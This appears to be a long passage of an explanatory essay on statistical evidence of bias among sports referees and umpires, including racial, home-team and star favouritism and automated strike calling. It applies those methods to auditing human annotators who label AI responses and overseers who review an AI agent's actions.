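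Readers debated whether that comparison is fair in the comments on *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. One likened the umpires' reasoning to that of employers who assume a Hispanic applicant is less able because of group averages in education. Another replied that no group loses from the umpires' habit, because batters gain in some counts and pitchers in others, and all of them know about it in advance. That reply works for the count, but it wouldn't for a tendency that always favours the same side, such as the one toward home pitchers.

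Kelly and Kapons report evidence, partly from umpires' calls, that prior beliefs also affect how people interpret what they see. An umpire who expects a ball may give that expectation too much weight. Comparing a rater's threshold with the threshold that would give the most accurate ratings, as in the table, can show whether the rater leans too far toward one answer.

For AI overseers, the most accurate threshold can be a dangerous one. Take an overseer with A's sensitivity who reviews an agent's actions, 2% of which are harmful. To make the fewest errors, this overseer should block so rarely that 93% of the harmful actions get through. They would be right about 98% of the time, about the same as someone who approved everything. If missing a harmful action is *k* times as bad as blocking a safe one, the best threshold becomes

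c = ln[(1 − s) / (k × s)] / d′

where *s* is now the share of harmful actions. With *k* at 49, the best threshold is zero, and the overseer catches 80% of the harmful actions but also blocks 20% of the safe ones. An auditor therefore can't call a threshold too high or too low without first settling how common the harmful actions are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Weaker raters may need to lean further

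The threshold in the last formula also depends on d′. A rater with low sensitivity learns less from looking at the case, and should rely more on base rates and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. So two raters with identical aims can have different thresholds because one is less skilled.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found that some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays much more often than others. Patients were assigned to radiologists more or less at random, so differences between the patients couldn't explain the gap. If the radiologists had differed only in their threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases. Instead, they tended to miss more, so they must also have been less skilled.

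The economists did not have a reference answer for every patient. They counted a miss when a radiologist cleared a patient who soon turned out to have pneumonia, and used a statistical model to estimate what they couldn't observe. They estimated that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists therefore sensibly diagnose on weaker evidence. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

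Raters A and C can reproduce the pattern. Suppose that half the answers are flawed and that missing a flaw is twice as bad as a false alarm. A does best by flagging 90% of the flawed answers and 33% of the sound ones. C does best by flagging 88% and 55%, so C flags more answers and still misses more flaws. A manager who saw only the number of flags might tell C to flag fewer, but using A's threshold would make C's results slightly worse. Raising C's sensitivity to A's level would reduce C's errors by about 30%, counting each missed flaw as two false alarms. The economists also concluded that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than imposing a uniform guideline.

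### A model for preference labels

An annotator who compares two responses isn't looking for a flaw, but the umpire's curve still applies. The distance from the edge of the zone becomes the gap in quality between the responses. Lee and colleagues add separate terms to their curve for influences such as the count, and an auditor can do the same for the order in which the responses appear and for their length:

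log-odds of choosing A = k × (quality of A − quality of B) + p × (order) + w × (length of A − length of B)

The order is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The log-odds convert to a probability as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but the quality gap comes from reference answers instead of from the labels. The slope *k* measures the annotator's sensitivity, and *p* and *w* measure how far order and length shift the threshold.

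Suppose an annotator has *k* = 1 per point of quality, *p* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3 per hundred words. If two responses are equally good, and A comes first and is a hundred words longer, the log-odds of picking A are 0.4, and the annotator picks it 60% of the time. Dividing *w* by *k* converts the length bias into points of quality, so this annotator treats a hundred extra words as worth 0.3 points. A second annotator with the same *p* and *w* but half the *k* would pick A just as often, but would treat the extra words as worth 0.6 points. A reward model trained on the second annotator's labels would give length twice as much weight relative to quality.

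The effect of response order is the easiest to measure. If the developer shows responses in random order, order has no bearing on quality, so an annotator who picks the first response significantly more than half the time is biased. Unlike most biases, this one can be detected without a known right answer.

Bias towards length is harder to measure, because longer responses are often better. If the auditor's quality scores are imprecise, *w* will partly reflect real differences in quality, and an annotator who judges only quality will seem to favour length. Padding a response with words that add nothing avoids this problem, because the auditor knows the longer version is no better. A later section covers the size of these effects in practice.

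An annotator who can't tell which of two responses is better may choose the longer one because longer responses are usually better. Like an umpire at 0–2, that annotator will be right more often. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Once training has made responses longer regardless of quality, length is no longer a good guide to which is better. An auditor of labels that will train a model therefore has reason to count this preference for length as a bias, even when it makes the annotator more accurate.

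## How have referees been tested for racial bias, and do the findings hold up?

An auditor can fit the umpire's curve only if a camera has recorded where each pitch went. Basketball has no such record for fouls. The best-known study of racial bias among officials, which covers the National Basketball Association (NBA), instead compares referees with one another. This comparison can reveal a bias without a reference answer for any single call, but it doesn't show whose calls are wrong.

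### Comparing referees with one another

Price and Wolfers (2007), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, tested whether the gap in foul rates between black and white players changed with the race of the referees, a comparison economists call a difference-in-differences. White players used to collect more fouls than black players, 4.97 against 4.33 for every 48 minutes on court (the length of a game), but that gap isn't evidence of bias because white players were also taller and heavier on average and more often played centre. A higher foul count from white referees than from black referees wouldn't mean much either, since some referees are stricter with everyone.

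The study covers the seasons from 1991–92 to 2003–04 and has 266,984 records, each for one player in one game. Three referees work each game. The published statistics give each player's fouls but not which referee called them, so the two economists used the number of white referees in the crew. They coded everyone as black or not black and loosely called the second group "white".

| White referees in the crew | Fouls on black players per 48 minutes | Fouls on white players per 48 minutes |
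|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 5.25 |
| One | 4.32 | 4.99 |
| Two | 4.34 | 4.99 |
| Three | 4.32 | 4.90 |

With no white referees, white players received 0.83 more fouls per 48 minutes than black players. With three, the gap was just under 0.6. All-black crews were rare, so they have little weight in a line fitted across all four crew types. On that line, going from no white referees to three raises a black player's fouls by an estimated 0.18 per 48 minutes relative to a white player's, with a 95% range of about 0.05 to 0.31.

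The comparison depends on how the league assigns referees. If it had sent white crews to games in which black players were likely to play roughly, the gap would have changed even if the referees were unbiased. The NBA called its assignments "completely arbitrary". Price and Wolfers checked, season by season, whether the number of white referees was related to the number of black players in the starting line-ups. They found a statistically significant relationship in one of the thirteen seasons, which could easily happen by chance.

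They then added fixed effects. A fixed effect is a separate baseline that the model estimates for each player, referee or game. In simplified form, the model is

foul rate = player's baseline + referees' baseline + β × B × W + chance

where B is 1 for a black player and 0 for a white one, and W is the share of the crew that is white. The player's baseline absorbs everything constant about him, such as his height or a clumsy style of defending, so the model compares each player with his own usual rate. The referees' baseline allows for strict and lenient officials. What remains in β is the extra effect of the pairing.

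Across nine versions, β ranged from 0.12 to 0.21 fouls per 48 minutes, or roughly 2.5% to 4.5% of the average foul rate. It was 0.19 in the strictest version, which used a separate baseline for each team in each game, so the estimate came only from differences between teammates in the same game.

At that rate, a black player who never left the court would receive about one extra foul every five games under all-white crews. But many players are affected at once and NBA games are often close, so the extra fouls can affect who wins. In a typical game, one team gives about 15% less of its playing time to black players than its opponent does. Price and Wolfers estimated that this team's chance of winning was 3.4 percentage points higher with an all-white crew than with an all-black one. That is one of their larger estimates, and some of their other models gave a figure nearer two points.

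### Whose calls were wrong?

White players received 5.25 fouls per 48 minutes from all-black crews and 4.90 from all-white crews. Random assignment shows that the two groups of referees differ, but not which group was wrong, because the correct rate is unknown. Black referees may have called too many fouls on white players, white referees may have called too few, or both groups may have been wrong. Data from more games would only make the estimate of the difference more precise.

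Price and Wolfers acknowledged this, but they tried to estimate how many fouls an unbiased referee would call on each player, using factors such as height, position and playing statistics. Relative to that estimate, 43 of 55 white referees favored white players and 18 of 29 black referees favored black players. They warned that this comparison needs much stronger assumptions than the main result, because it is valid only if the model accounts for every legitimate reason why black and white players' foul rates differ.

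In the table, fouls called against black players hardly changed with the racial makeup of the crew, while fouls called against white players fell as the number of white referees rose. Black players may therefore have been disadvantaged mainly because white referees were lenient with white players, or black referees may have been harder on white players.

Players might also behave differently depending on who is refereeing. The economist Samwick (2007) pointed out that if they did, every call could be correct and the statistical pattern would still be there. Price and Wolfers reasoned that rougher play should produce more blocked shots and steals as well as more fouls, but they found no rise in blocks or steals when the referees were of the other race. Accuracy on free throws, which players take unopposed and referees can't influence, didn't change either. These checks make Samwick's explanation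 less likely, but ruling it out would require reviewing the contact itself.

A subtler possibility is that white and black referees watch for different kinds of play, and that black and white players differ in how often they make those plays. Fixed effects don't remove this, because it depends on the combination of referee and player. Price and Wolfers therefore let the effects of a player's size, position, experience and statistical record differ between white and black crews in their model, and the estimate barely changed.

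### The league's own study

The NBA had better data because it knew which referee had called each foul. Its consultants, the Segal Company, analysed about 148,000 calls from November 2004 to January 2007 and concluded there was "no material relationship between race and calling". Their main evidence was that a model using the past averages of players, teams, referees and venues explained 14% of the variation in calls, and adding race left the figure at 14%.

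That is a weak test because fouls vary widely from game to game for reasons unrelated to the referee. A bias as large as the one Price and Wolfers reported would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in foul rates, which is too small to appear in a percentage rounded to the nearest whole number. The consultants also reported that the race variables they tested individually weren't statistically significant, which would have been better evidence.

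Wolfers disputed that too, writing in *Understanding the NBA Analysis* (Wolfers, 2007) that three of the league's models addressed the question, that two found statistically significant own-race bias, and that the third ignored differences in playing style. ESPN's *Even NBA study might confirm racial bias in officiating* gives the count as three of four. Thomas Miles of the University of Chicago, the outside expert ESPN consulted, sided with Wolfers. The league never released the underlying data, so outsiders could not settle the matter.

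The consultants wrote that even if the number of calls varied with race, "the real question" was whether the calls were correct. Better statistics could not resolve that criticism. They reviewed a season and a half of calls and found no material difference in accuracy across combinations of referee and player race. But their summary does not mention checking for fouls that referees missed.

During the 2014–15 season the NBA began publishing a review of the last two minutes of close games, in which senior staff grade both the fouls referees called and the contact they let go. In *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2022) used these reviews to test for racial bias, with assistants watching the videos to identify the referee responsible for each decision. The study found no racial bias in the fouls referees called, or in those they called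 wrongly, but did find it in the fouls they wrongly let go. Black referees were more likely to miss fouls by black players, unless both of their colleagues were white. White referees favoured white players only when both colleagues were black.

The study's proposed explanation is that the two errors carry different penalties. Referees who called more fouls wrongly were less likely to be chosen for the playoffs, which pay extra, while missing fouls made no difference. The results for particular combinations of colleagues are less secure than the overall finding, since they come from dividing the data several ways. It can also be hard to tell from a video which of the three referees should have called a missed foul, and the reference answers rest on expert judgment. Still, the study separates wrongly called fouls from missed ones, which a count of fouls mixes together. An auditor who reviewed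 only the actions that AI overseers blocked would miss the same kind of favouritism in the actions they allowed.

### Did baseball umpires favour pitchers of their own race?

A single umpire calls every pitch in a baseball game, so researchers know who made each decision. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007) classified pitchers and umpires as white, Hispanic, black or Asian and analysed 1.13 million called pitches from 2004 to 2006, about 32% of which were strikes. With fixed effects for pitcher, umpire, batter and catcher, a match between the umpire's and pitcher's race or ethnicity raised the chance of a strike by 0.27 percentage points. That could easily have been chance, because a difference at least this large would turn up about 12% of the time if there were no effect (p = 0.12).

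The study became famous for finding that the same-race advantage varied with how closely umpires were watched. Eleven of the thirty ballparks had QuesTec cameras, which the league used to grade umpires. The advantage was 0.63 points and statistically significant in parks without the cameras, and −0.35 points and not significant in parks with them. Umpires rotate through the parks, so the same people appeared in both groups. The advantage also showed up only in poorly attended games and only on pitches that couldn't end the batter's turn. Parsons and his co-authors concluded that umpires discriminated when it carried little risk for them.

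Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) extended the data to 2008 for the published version, *Strike Three*. The working paper said the effect existed "only" where scrutiny was low, while the published abstract says "mainly". The abstract also says that pitchers who expected bias threw more pitches that left the umpire little discretion, such as fastballs over the plate. If so, the share of strikes reflects both the pitchers' reaction and the umpire's judgment, and the two can offset each other.

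Other researchers did not find a stable effect. *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* (Tainsky, Mills and Winfree, 2015) found that the evidence depended on how the model was specified. *The Connection Between Race and Called Strikes and Balls* (Hamrick and Rasp) covered more seasons and found little sign that a racial match mattered.

The results conflict partly because very few umpires weren't white. A same-race effect depends heavily on how minority umpires treat minority pitchers, but in the 2004–2006 data Hispanic umpires called only 7,323 pitches by Hispanic pitchers, and black umpires called only 1,765 by black pitchers. Together these were less than 1% of all pitches. Chance alone can move the strike rate by about 1.1 percentage points either way in the Hispanic group and 2.2 in the black group, which is more than the 0.27-point effect the researchers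 were looking for.

Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, approximately reproduced the result for poorly attended games. But removing just one umpire, either the Hispanic or the black umpire who most favoured pitchers of his own group, made the result no longer statistically significant. Removing the three minority umpires who most favoured pitchers of their own group almost eliminated the bias.

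Birnbaum also objected to the original model's assumption that every group of umpires had the same degree of own-race bias. Under that assumption, umpires had called 2,891 extra strikes, all but 27 of them by white umpires for white pitchers. But Birnbaum showed that the data fit equally well if white umpires were unbiased and the few minority umpires were biased. In that case, bias affected only about a hundred calls, and minority pitchers benefited on balance. He still thought there was some evidence of bias, but the data couldn't show how much or which umpires were responsible.

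The 2007 analysis had no data on pitch locations, so it couldn't separate an umpire's generosity from a pitcher's better throwing that day. With locations, researchers can compare calls on nearly identical pitches and remove much of this noise. But locations can't make up for having so few minority umpires. Even from millions of pitches, researchers can learn little about black umpires in general if only five or so people made the calls.

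### What happened after the publicity

In May 2007 the *New York Times* put the NBA study on its front page, and players and the league's commissioner argued about it in public. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compared the seasons before and after this publicity. In the four seasons from 2003–04 to 2006–07, the own-race effect was 0.23 fouls per 48 minutes, slightly larger than in the original study. This was a useful replication, although the 2007 working paper had already included the first of those seasons. In the next four seasons the effect was almost exactly zero.

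The authors attribute the change to referees' awareness of their own bias. League officials told the authors that the league had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, and the league had not started using many more mixed-race crews.

The evidence for a real change is weaker than the two estimates suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.23 runs from slightly below zero to about 0.48, so the drop is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. There was also no comparison group, so other changes in NBA refereeing around 2007 could have contributed, and fouls did become less common for both black and white players.

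The women's league, the WNBA, had separate referees at the time. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) studied the league to see how the publicity affected referees who had not been accused of anything. They measured race using human raters and a facial-recognition model called FairFace. They also measured skin tone from photographs on a lightness scale from 0 to 100, and calculated the difference between each player's skin tone and the referees'.

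Colombe and his co-authors found no significant bias in 2004–2006. From 2007 to 2010, players received fewer fouls from referees who looked less like them. Each point of difference in skin lightness was associated with 0.02 fewer fouls per 40 minutes, the length of a WNBA game, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.003). The researchers call this overcorrection and report that it had disappeared by 2011–2014.

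The result for skin tone is fairly strong, but the interpretation of it is less certain. Using the human raters' coding, the 95% range for the early period is −0.23 to 0.44 fouls per 40 minutes. The NBA's bias before the publicity, converted to 40 minutes, was 0.19, so the WNBA could have had just as much without the study detecting it. The estimate for 2011–2014 was 0.22, which was also not significant but would be a substantial own-race bias if real. "Overcorrection" also implies that referees went past the correct number of fouls, and the study has no record of which calls were correct.

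Even the way race was coded affected whether the 2007–2010 effect was statistically significant. The human raters and FairFace agreed about 95% of the time, yet the effect was significant with the human coding (−0.26, p = 0.046) and not with FairFace's (−0.18, p = 0.205). The two estimates are close, but someone who checked only whether each passed the usual 5% cut-off would think the methods disagreed.

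### One data set, 29 answers

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave 29 teams of researchers the same data on football players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and asked them whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match.

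Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates of the odds ratio, the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players relative to light-skinned players, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If light-skinned players received 40 red cards in 10,000 appearances, dark-skinned players would receive about 36 in the same number of appearances by the lowest estimate, about 52 by the median and about 116 by the highest.

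The teams used different statistical models and 21 different combinations of adjustments for factors such as a player's position or league. Neither their expertise nor what they had expected to find explained much of the spread in their estimates. Most of the estimates pointed the same way, but the spread shows that a single team's margin of error can be far too narrow, because it accounts for chance but not for the other reasonable analyses the team could have run.

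None of the 29 teams had data on how many red cards each player had deserved, only on how many he had received.

### What an audit of AI raters can copy

Suppose a developer suspects that left-wing and right-wing annotators favour chatbot replies that lean their own way. If annotators choose their own tasks, the two groups may rate different replies, and a gap in their ratings could come from the replies rather than bias. Assigning replies at random removes that problem. The developer can then test whether the difference in ratings between left-leaning and right-leaning replies changes with the annotator's politics.

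This is easier than in sport in two respects. A written reply can't adjust to the person judging it, as a basketball player might, and an auditor can give the same reply to both groups of raters, whereas no two crews referee the same game. The fixed effect for each reply then controls for everything about its quality.

The audit still needs about 4,900 judgments in each of the four combinations of annotator and reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference-in-differences, assuming annotators approve about half the replies and every judgment is independent. It also needs many annotators in both groups, or one unusual person could produce the result, as Birnbaum found with umpires.

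The auditor should write down the main comparison, the adjustments and the method for classifying annotators before looking at the results. Parsons and his co-authors had a sensible reason to separate monitored from unmonitored parks, but readers can't easily tell a predicted pattern from one noticed afterwards. An auditor who finds an unexpected pattern can test it on new data, as Pope and his co-authors did with later NBA seasons. It also helps to rerun the analysis with other reasonable models and publish the full range of estimates.

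Even a well-run comparison would show only that the two groups of annotators differ. To find out which group is making mistakes, the auditor could plant the same kinds of factual error in left-leaning and right-leaning replies and leave other replies sound. The auditor would then record the errors each group misses and the sound replies it wrongly marks down. If left-wing annotators miss 30% of the errors in left-leaning replies and 20% in right-leaning ones, while right-wing annotators miss 20% in both, the most likely explanation is that the left-wing group is being lenient toward its own side.

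## Do crowds and reputations sway referees?

In most sports, home teams win more often than visitors, which is called home advantage. A league can have a large home advantage and perfectly fair officials, though fans often take home advantage as proof of home bias, meaning that officials err in the home side's favour.

*During and after COVID-19* (Schank, Voigt and Orthey, 2024) reports that home teams in Germany's top football division won 45% of matches between 2016 and 2024, and visitors won 30%. Home teams took 14.2 shots a match against the visitors' 11.8, so they would probably have won more often under any referee. Referees also called fewer fouls against home teams, 11.6 a match compared with 12.1 against visitors. Visitors may foul more because they spend more time defending, or referees may overlook fouls by the home side. The statistics can't separate these explanations because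 they count only the fouls that referees called.

The same uncertainty arises in other sports. In *A Bayesian analysis of home advantage in professional squash*, Greengard and Takriti (2025) estimate that playing in one's own country raises the chance of winning against an equal opponent from 50% to about 58% for men and about 56% for women. They did not investigate why, but possible causes include refereeing, familiar courts and the effect of a friendly crowd on the players.

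### Extra time for the home side

One way to isolate the referee's part is to study a decision that depends little on how well each team plays. *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) examines stoppage time, which football referees add at the end of each half to make up for interruptions such as injuries and substitutions. Referees decide how much to add, and if the teams are one goal apart, more stoppage time helps whichever is behind. An injury takes up the same amount of time whoever is winning, but referees in Spain added more time when the home team was behind than when it was ahead.

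*Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Békés, Borza and Fleck, 2024) repeated the Spanish test on five European leagues from 2011 to 2021. In 6,667 matches with a one-goal margin after 90 minutes, referees added 12.4 seconds more stoppage time when the home team was behind than when it was ahead. The paper reports that the gap in the Spanish data was about 110 seconds.

This could have an innocent explanation. Visitors might waste more time when they lead, or referees might let a final attack finish. Békés and colleagues therefore measured how long the ball was out of play and how far up the field the losing team was passing. After they allowed for these and other factors, the gap was 13.4 seconds (95% range about 10 to 17), or roughly 5% of the average stoppage time. As with the comparison of black and white basketball referees, the gap doesn't show which decisions were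 wrong.

The effect on results is small. Békés and his co-authors estimate that the leading clubs, which gain up to 30 seconds, earn almost 0.4 extra league points over a 38-match season. But that estimate seems to include every match. The bias can help a club only at home, and a typical team has about seven home matches a season with a one-goal margin after 90 minutes. The gain from those matches alone is less than 0.1 points.

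Referees also seem to respond to the stakes. *Objective calls under the spotlight* reports that at the World Cup and the European Championship, where few teams play at home, referees add more time to the second half than to the first, even after allowing for major stoppages. At the World Cup, they also add more when the score is close.

### Matches without crowds

Garicano and his co-authors found that the bias was larger when attendance was higher, and thought that referees were trying to please the crowd. But large crowds usually go to see famous clubs. In the data from the five leagues, the identity of the home team, the league, the season and the visitors' popularity explain 75% of the variation in how full a stadium was, so researchers couldn't separate the crowd's influence from the club's using attendance alone.

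In 2020 the pandemic removed the crowds from football matches while the clubs stayed the same. German teams played the last nine rounds of the 2019–20 season in empty stadiums, and Schank and colleagues found that the home side's chance of winning fell by 13 percentage points. Visitors won more of these matches than home teams did. But in the following season, also played mostly without spectators, home advantage was almost back to its usual level. Teams may have grown used to playing without crowds, or the disruption of the lockdown may have caused the first drop. Studies that examined European leagues separately mostly found a drop only in Germany and a few other countries.

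Those results concern home advantage. To measure home bias, researchers looked at cards and fouls. Schank and his co-authors cite German studies in which, without a crowd, home teams received more yellow cards and visitors received fewer cards. Békés and colleagues list four more studies, from several countries, in which the home side's disciplinary advantage changed substantially. Referees may no longer have felt pressure from the crowd. But German home teams also ran less in empty stadiums, and they may have earned the extra cards by defending badly.

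Referees added 13.7 seconds of stoppage time for a losing home team in normal matches and only about one second less in empty stadiums. The 95% range for that change runs from about 11 seconds less to 9 seconds more, so the crowd can't explain all of the bias but could still explain more than half. Békés and his co-authors conclude that the crowd isn't the cause, which is a little too strong.

One explanation is that the home club puts pressure on the referee. Club staff look after the referee for much of the day, and star players argue with decisions they dislike, so stronger clubs may have more influence. A losing home team gained 23 seconds of stoppage time if it finished the season in the top six and 11 if it didn't. The estimated gain was about 30 seconds when the best team hosted the worst, and roughly zero when the worst hosted the best. Referees with a larger bias were no more likely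 to get prestigious European matches, so they don't seem to have been rewarded for it. This pattern fits the explanation, but nobody has measured the pressure that clubs put on referees.

The evidence from basketball is also mixed. In *Home is where the hustle is*, Leota, Hoffman and colleagues studied the NBA's 2020–21 season, when 53.4% of 1,080 games had no crowd. With a crowd, home teams won more of the rebounds, a sign of effort, but the difference in fouls between the teams did not change. Inside Science describes an analysis of 100,000 college games in which referees appeared to favour the home team more when the crowd was larger. That analysis relied on box scores, which record what each team did but not whether the calls were right. Larger crowds may also be more common when the home team is stronger.

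### Expert review of each call

The NBA's reviews of the last two minutes of close games, which Mocan and Osborne-Christenson used to study race, make it easier to separate bias from better play because they identify referees' mistakes. A home team that plays better should commit fewer fouls, but a fair referee shouldn't make more mistakes in its favour.

Gong (2022), in *The Effect of the Crowd on Home Bias*, used these reviews to compare games from 2017 to 2020 with games in empty arenas in 2020–21. The crowd did not cause referees to treat home and away teams differently. As Békés and colleagues point out, Gong found no home bias even before the pandemic, so removing the crowd could not have reduced it.

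The league's published reviews are better evidence than a count of fouls, but they cover only the minutes that referees know the league will review. Referees may be more careful then than in the first half. An auditor's main concern is that the reviewers can see which team is at home. If they share a referee's bias, it won't appear in the data.

Cameras aren't subject to home bias, and they revealed the small bias toward home pitchers that Mills measured in American baseball. Whether officials favour the home side seems to vary between sports, and perhaps between leagues.

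### Replacing the umpire

The most direct way to measure the effect of human discretion is to remove it. In 2024 South Korea's top baseball league began using cameras and a computer to make every ball-strike decision and send it to the umpire's earpiece. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, by the economists Cho and Lee, covers 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026, including about 657,000 called pitches.

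The machine changed two things at once. It ignores the situation, such as the count or who is batting, and it also uses a strike zone with a different shape. Cho and Lee separate these by comparing the chance of a strike call for pitches in the same place:

machine − umpire = (machine − average umpire) − (umpire − average umpire)

"Umpire" here means the chance that an umpire calls a strike in the particular situation, and "average umpire" means that chance across all situations. The first bracket is the effect of the new shape, and the second is the effect of removing the umpire's discretion. Suppose umpires call a certain pitch a strike 50% of the time on average, but 43% when the batter has two strikes. If the machine always calls it a strike, the chance for a batter with two strikes rises by 57 percentage points, 50 from the new shape and 7 from removing the umpire's discretion.

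To measure discretion, Cho and Lee studied about 200,000 called pitches within 5.5 centimetres of the strike zone's edge. They compared pitches that crossed the plate in the same patch, 3 centimetres wide by 2% of the batter's height. The table gives the percentage-point differences in the chance of a strike.

| Situation | Under umpires | Change under the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Batter ahead in the count (2–0, 3–0 or 3–1) | +6.1 | −5.5 |
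| Batter has two strikes | −6.7 | +6.9 |
| Star batter | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Batter on the home team | +0.15 | −0.12 |

The count affected umpires' calls far more than any other factor, but it has no detectable effect on the machine's calls. Molyneux showed with American data that an umpire who adjusts for the count may be making sensible use of base rates, so not all of what the machine removed was a fault.

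Korean umpires did not favour the home team. The 95% range for the estimated change under the machine extends about half a percentage point either side of zero, while Mills's figure implies a difference of nearly two points on a pitch with an even chance of being called a strike. The comparison is rough because some of the Korean pitches were easier to call.

Catchers also lost some influence from "framing", the skill of catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike. Under human umpires, the catchers who gained the most strikes in half of a season's games tended to gain the most in the other half too, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.81. Under the machine, the differences between catchers were no larger than chance would produce. Framing changes how a pitch looks without changing where it went. A confident tone or tidy formatting may similarly sway annotators without making an answer more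 accurate.

### A zone that grows with the batter

The overall share of called pitches that were strikes barely changed, from 32.3% in 2023 to 32.4% in 2024. The zone had moved without growing. *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball-Strike System in Professional Baseball* (Lee, Han and Ko, 2024), an early study of 2,515 games, also found this.

Umpires had made almost no allowance for height. The top of their zone was about 102 centimetres above the ground for the shortest batters and 105 for the tallest. The machine scales the zone to each batter's registered height, which put the top at 110 centimetres for the tallest group. Compared with the umpires' zone, the machine's zone raised the share of high pitches called strikes by 0.75 points more for each extra centimetre of a batter's height.

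The machine also treats left- and right-handed players alike, which umpires did not. When a left-handed pitcher faced a left-handed batter, umpires called strikes on 22% of pitches just off the inside edge, while the machine calls strikes on 42%.

Cho and Lee attribute these changes to the rule's design, not to the removal of bias. Whether that is right depends on which zone counts as correct. If the zone should grow with the batter, as both the machine's rule and the American rulebook imply, umpires had been too generous to tall batters, and an auditor could fairly call that a bias.

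Either way, the effect on games was slight. Few pitches land in the affected areas, and batters swing at many of those. Even the most affected batters, left-handers facing left-handed pitchers, would have received only one extra strike every 23 turns at bat.

### Do stars get better calls?

Jerry Kim and Brayden King tested whether umpires in American baseball favoured well-known pitchers in 2008 and 2009, as Kellogg Insight's *Calling a Strike a Strike* describes. Mic's *Columbia Business School Professors Say Umpires Favor All-Star Pitchers* reports that pitchers with at least five appearances in the All-Star Game, an annual match between the league's leading players, were 16% more likely than others to have a ball wrongly called a strike. They were also 9% less likely to have a strike wrongly called a ball. At the error rates Mills found for 2015, these relative changes would amount to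 about 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points.

The Korean estimate for batters is similar. Cho and Lee counted a batter as a star if he reached base more often than 80% of regular batters in the previous season. On pitches in the same small area near the edge of the strike zone, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike against a star than against other batters.

The result is fairly fragile, because the change under the machine is no longer statistically significant if the patches are twice as wide or if only the top 10% of batters count as stars. The machine can't favour anyone, yet star batters still seem to get between 0.2 and 0.4 points fewer strikes under it. That gap probably comes from small differences in where pitches landed within each patch, which may also explain part of the 1.5 points. Even if all 1.5 points came from favouritism, the effect was only about one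 run per star in a season.

Song, Kang and Paulsen (2026) found that top Korean batters walked less, struck out more and reached base less often in 2024 than in 2023, according to Popular Science. Other aspects of their batting declined less, so the team concluded that the calls had changed rather than the players.

Cho and Lee agree that umpires probably favoured stars, but dispute how much it mattered. They used weighted on-base average, which scores each turn at bat by how much its result usually adds to a team's runs. Stars' averages fell by 22 thousandths relative to other batters when 2023 was the only season before the machine in the comparison, as in the work of Song's team. When Cho and Lee included 2022, the fall was 6 thousandths and could easily be due to chance. The calls that stars lost would explain a fall of about 2 thousandths.

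Stars may have had an unusually good 2023. Batting results also depend on much besides the calls, and in 2024 the league restricted where fielders could stand and pitchers began to throw higher. The 95% range of Cho and Lee's estimate includes a fall of up to 19 thousandths, so stars may have lost more than the estimate suggests. But even the largest favours Cho and Lee measured in the calls are far too small to explain a fall of 22 thousandths.

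### Hiding the name from AI raters

People who rate AI work without a crowd, but they may know which company's model wrote a response, how earlier annotators voted or which verdict their employer would like. Song's team recommends blind reviews as one way to reduce favouritism at work, according to Popular Science. Hiding this information is also a good way to test whether it biases ratings of AI.

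A developer could test the effect of a company's name by showing the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups of annotators and revealing the names to only one group. Suppose a famous company's model wins 58% of the comparisons when annotators see its name and 54% when they don't. These annotators do prefer the model, but the extra four points come from the name. The developer couldn't work this out from the 58% alone, just as you can't tell from a team's home wins how much is due to good play and how much to refereeing that favors the home team.

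The developer would need about 2,450 independent judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect. Detecting a 1.5-point effect, the size found for star batters in Korea, would take about 17,400 in each group.

Visible votes cause a different problem by making annotators' errors less independent. If five annotators are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when they answer independently, but only 75% of the time if the last four copy the first. Developers can avoid this by hiding earlier votes until each annotator has answered. To measure how much the majority sways annotators, they could take questions with known answers that the earlier majority got wrong and show the real votes to a random half of annotators. The test needs such questions because, when the majority is right, an annotator who copies it gives the same answer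 as one who judges well.

An employer's wishes are harder to hide, since raters can infer them from the instructions or from which labels managers question. For example, an overseer may know that blocking an agent's action will delay a product launch. To test the effect, the developer could send the same set of harmful and harmless actions to two groups of overseers and tell only one group the launch date. If the group that knows the date approves more actions of both kinds, the deadline has probably lowered its threshold for approval. If it approves more harmful actions but fewer harmless ones, it has become worse at telling them apart, perhaps because it is rushing.

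Blinding can also be incomplete. Referees in empty stadiums still knew which club was famous, and annotators may recognise a model by its style even when its name is hidden. The developer can ask annotators afterwards to guess which model wrote each response. If they guess better than chance, the test has probably underestimated the effect of the name.

Sometimes a name is useful evidence, as the count is for an umpire. An overseer with little time may make fewer mistakes if they know which agents are usually reliable. Preference labels are different because the reward model normally sees only the text. If annotators favour a famous company's responses because of the name, the reward model will learn to reward the stylistic features those responses share.

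## Do fatigue and the order of cases make raters less accurate?

A rater may also judge the same case differently depending on when it comes up. An annotator might grow careless toward the end of a day of comparisons, or an overseer who has just approved three actions might feel that a refusal is due. Baseball is well suited to studying these effects because one umpire makes a long series of calls in each game, and all of them can be checked against camera data.

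### How umpires spend their attention

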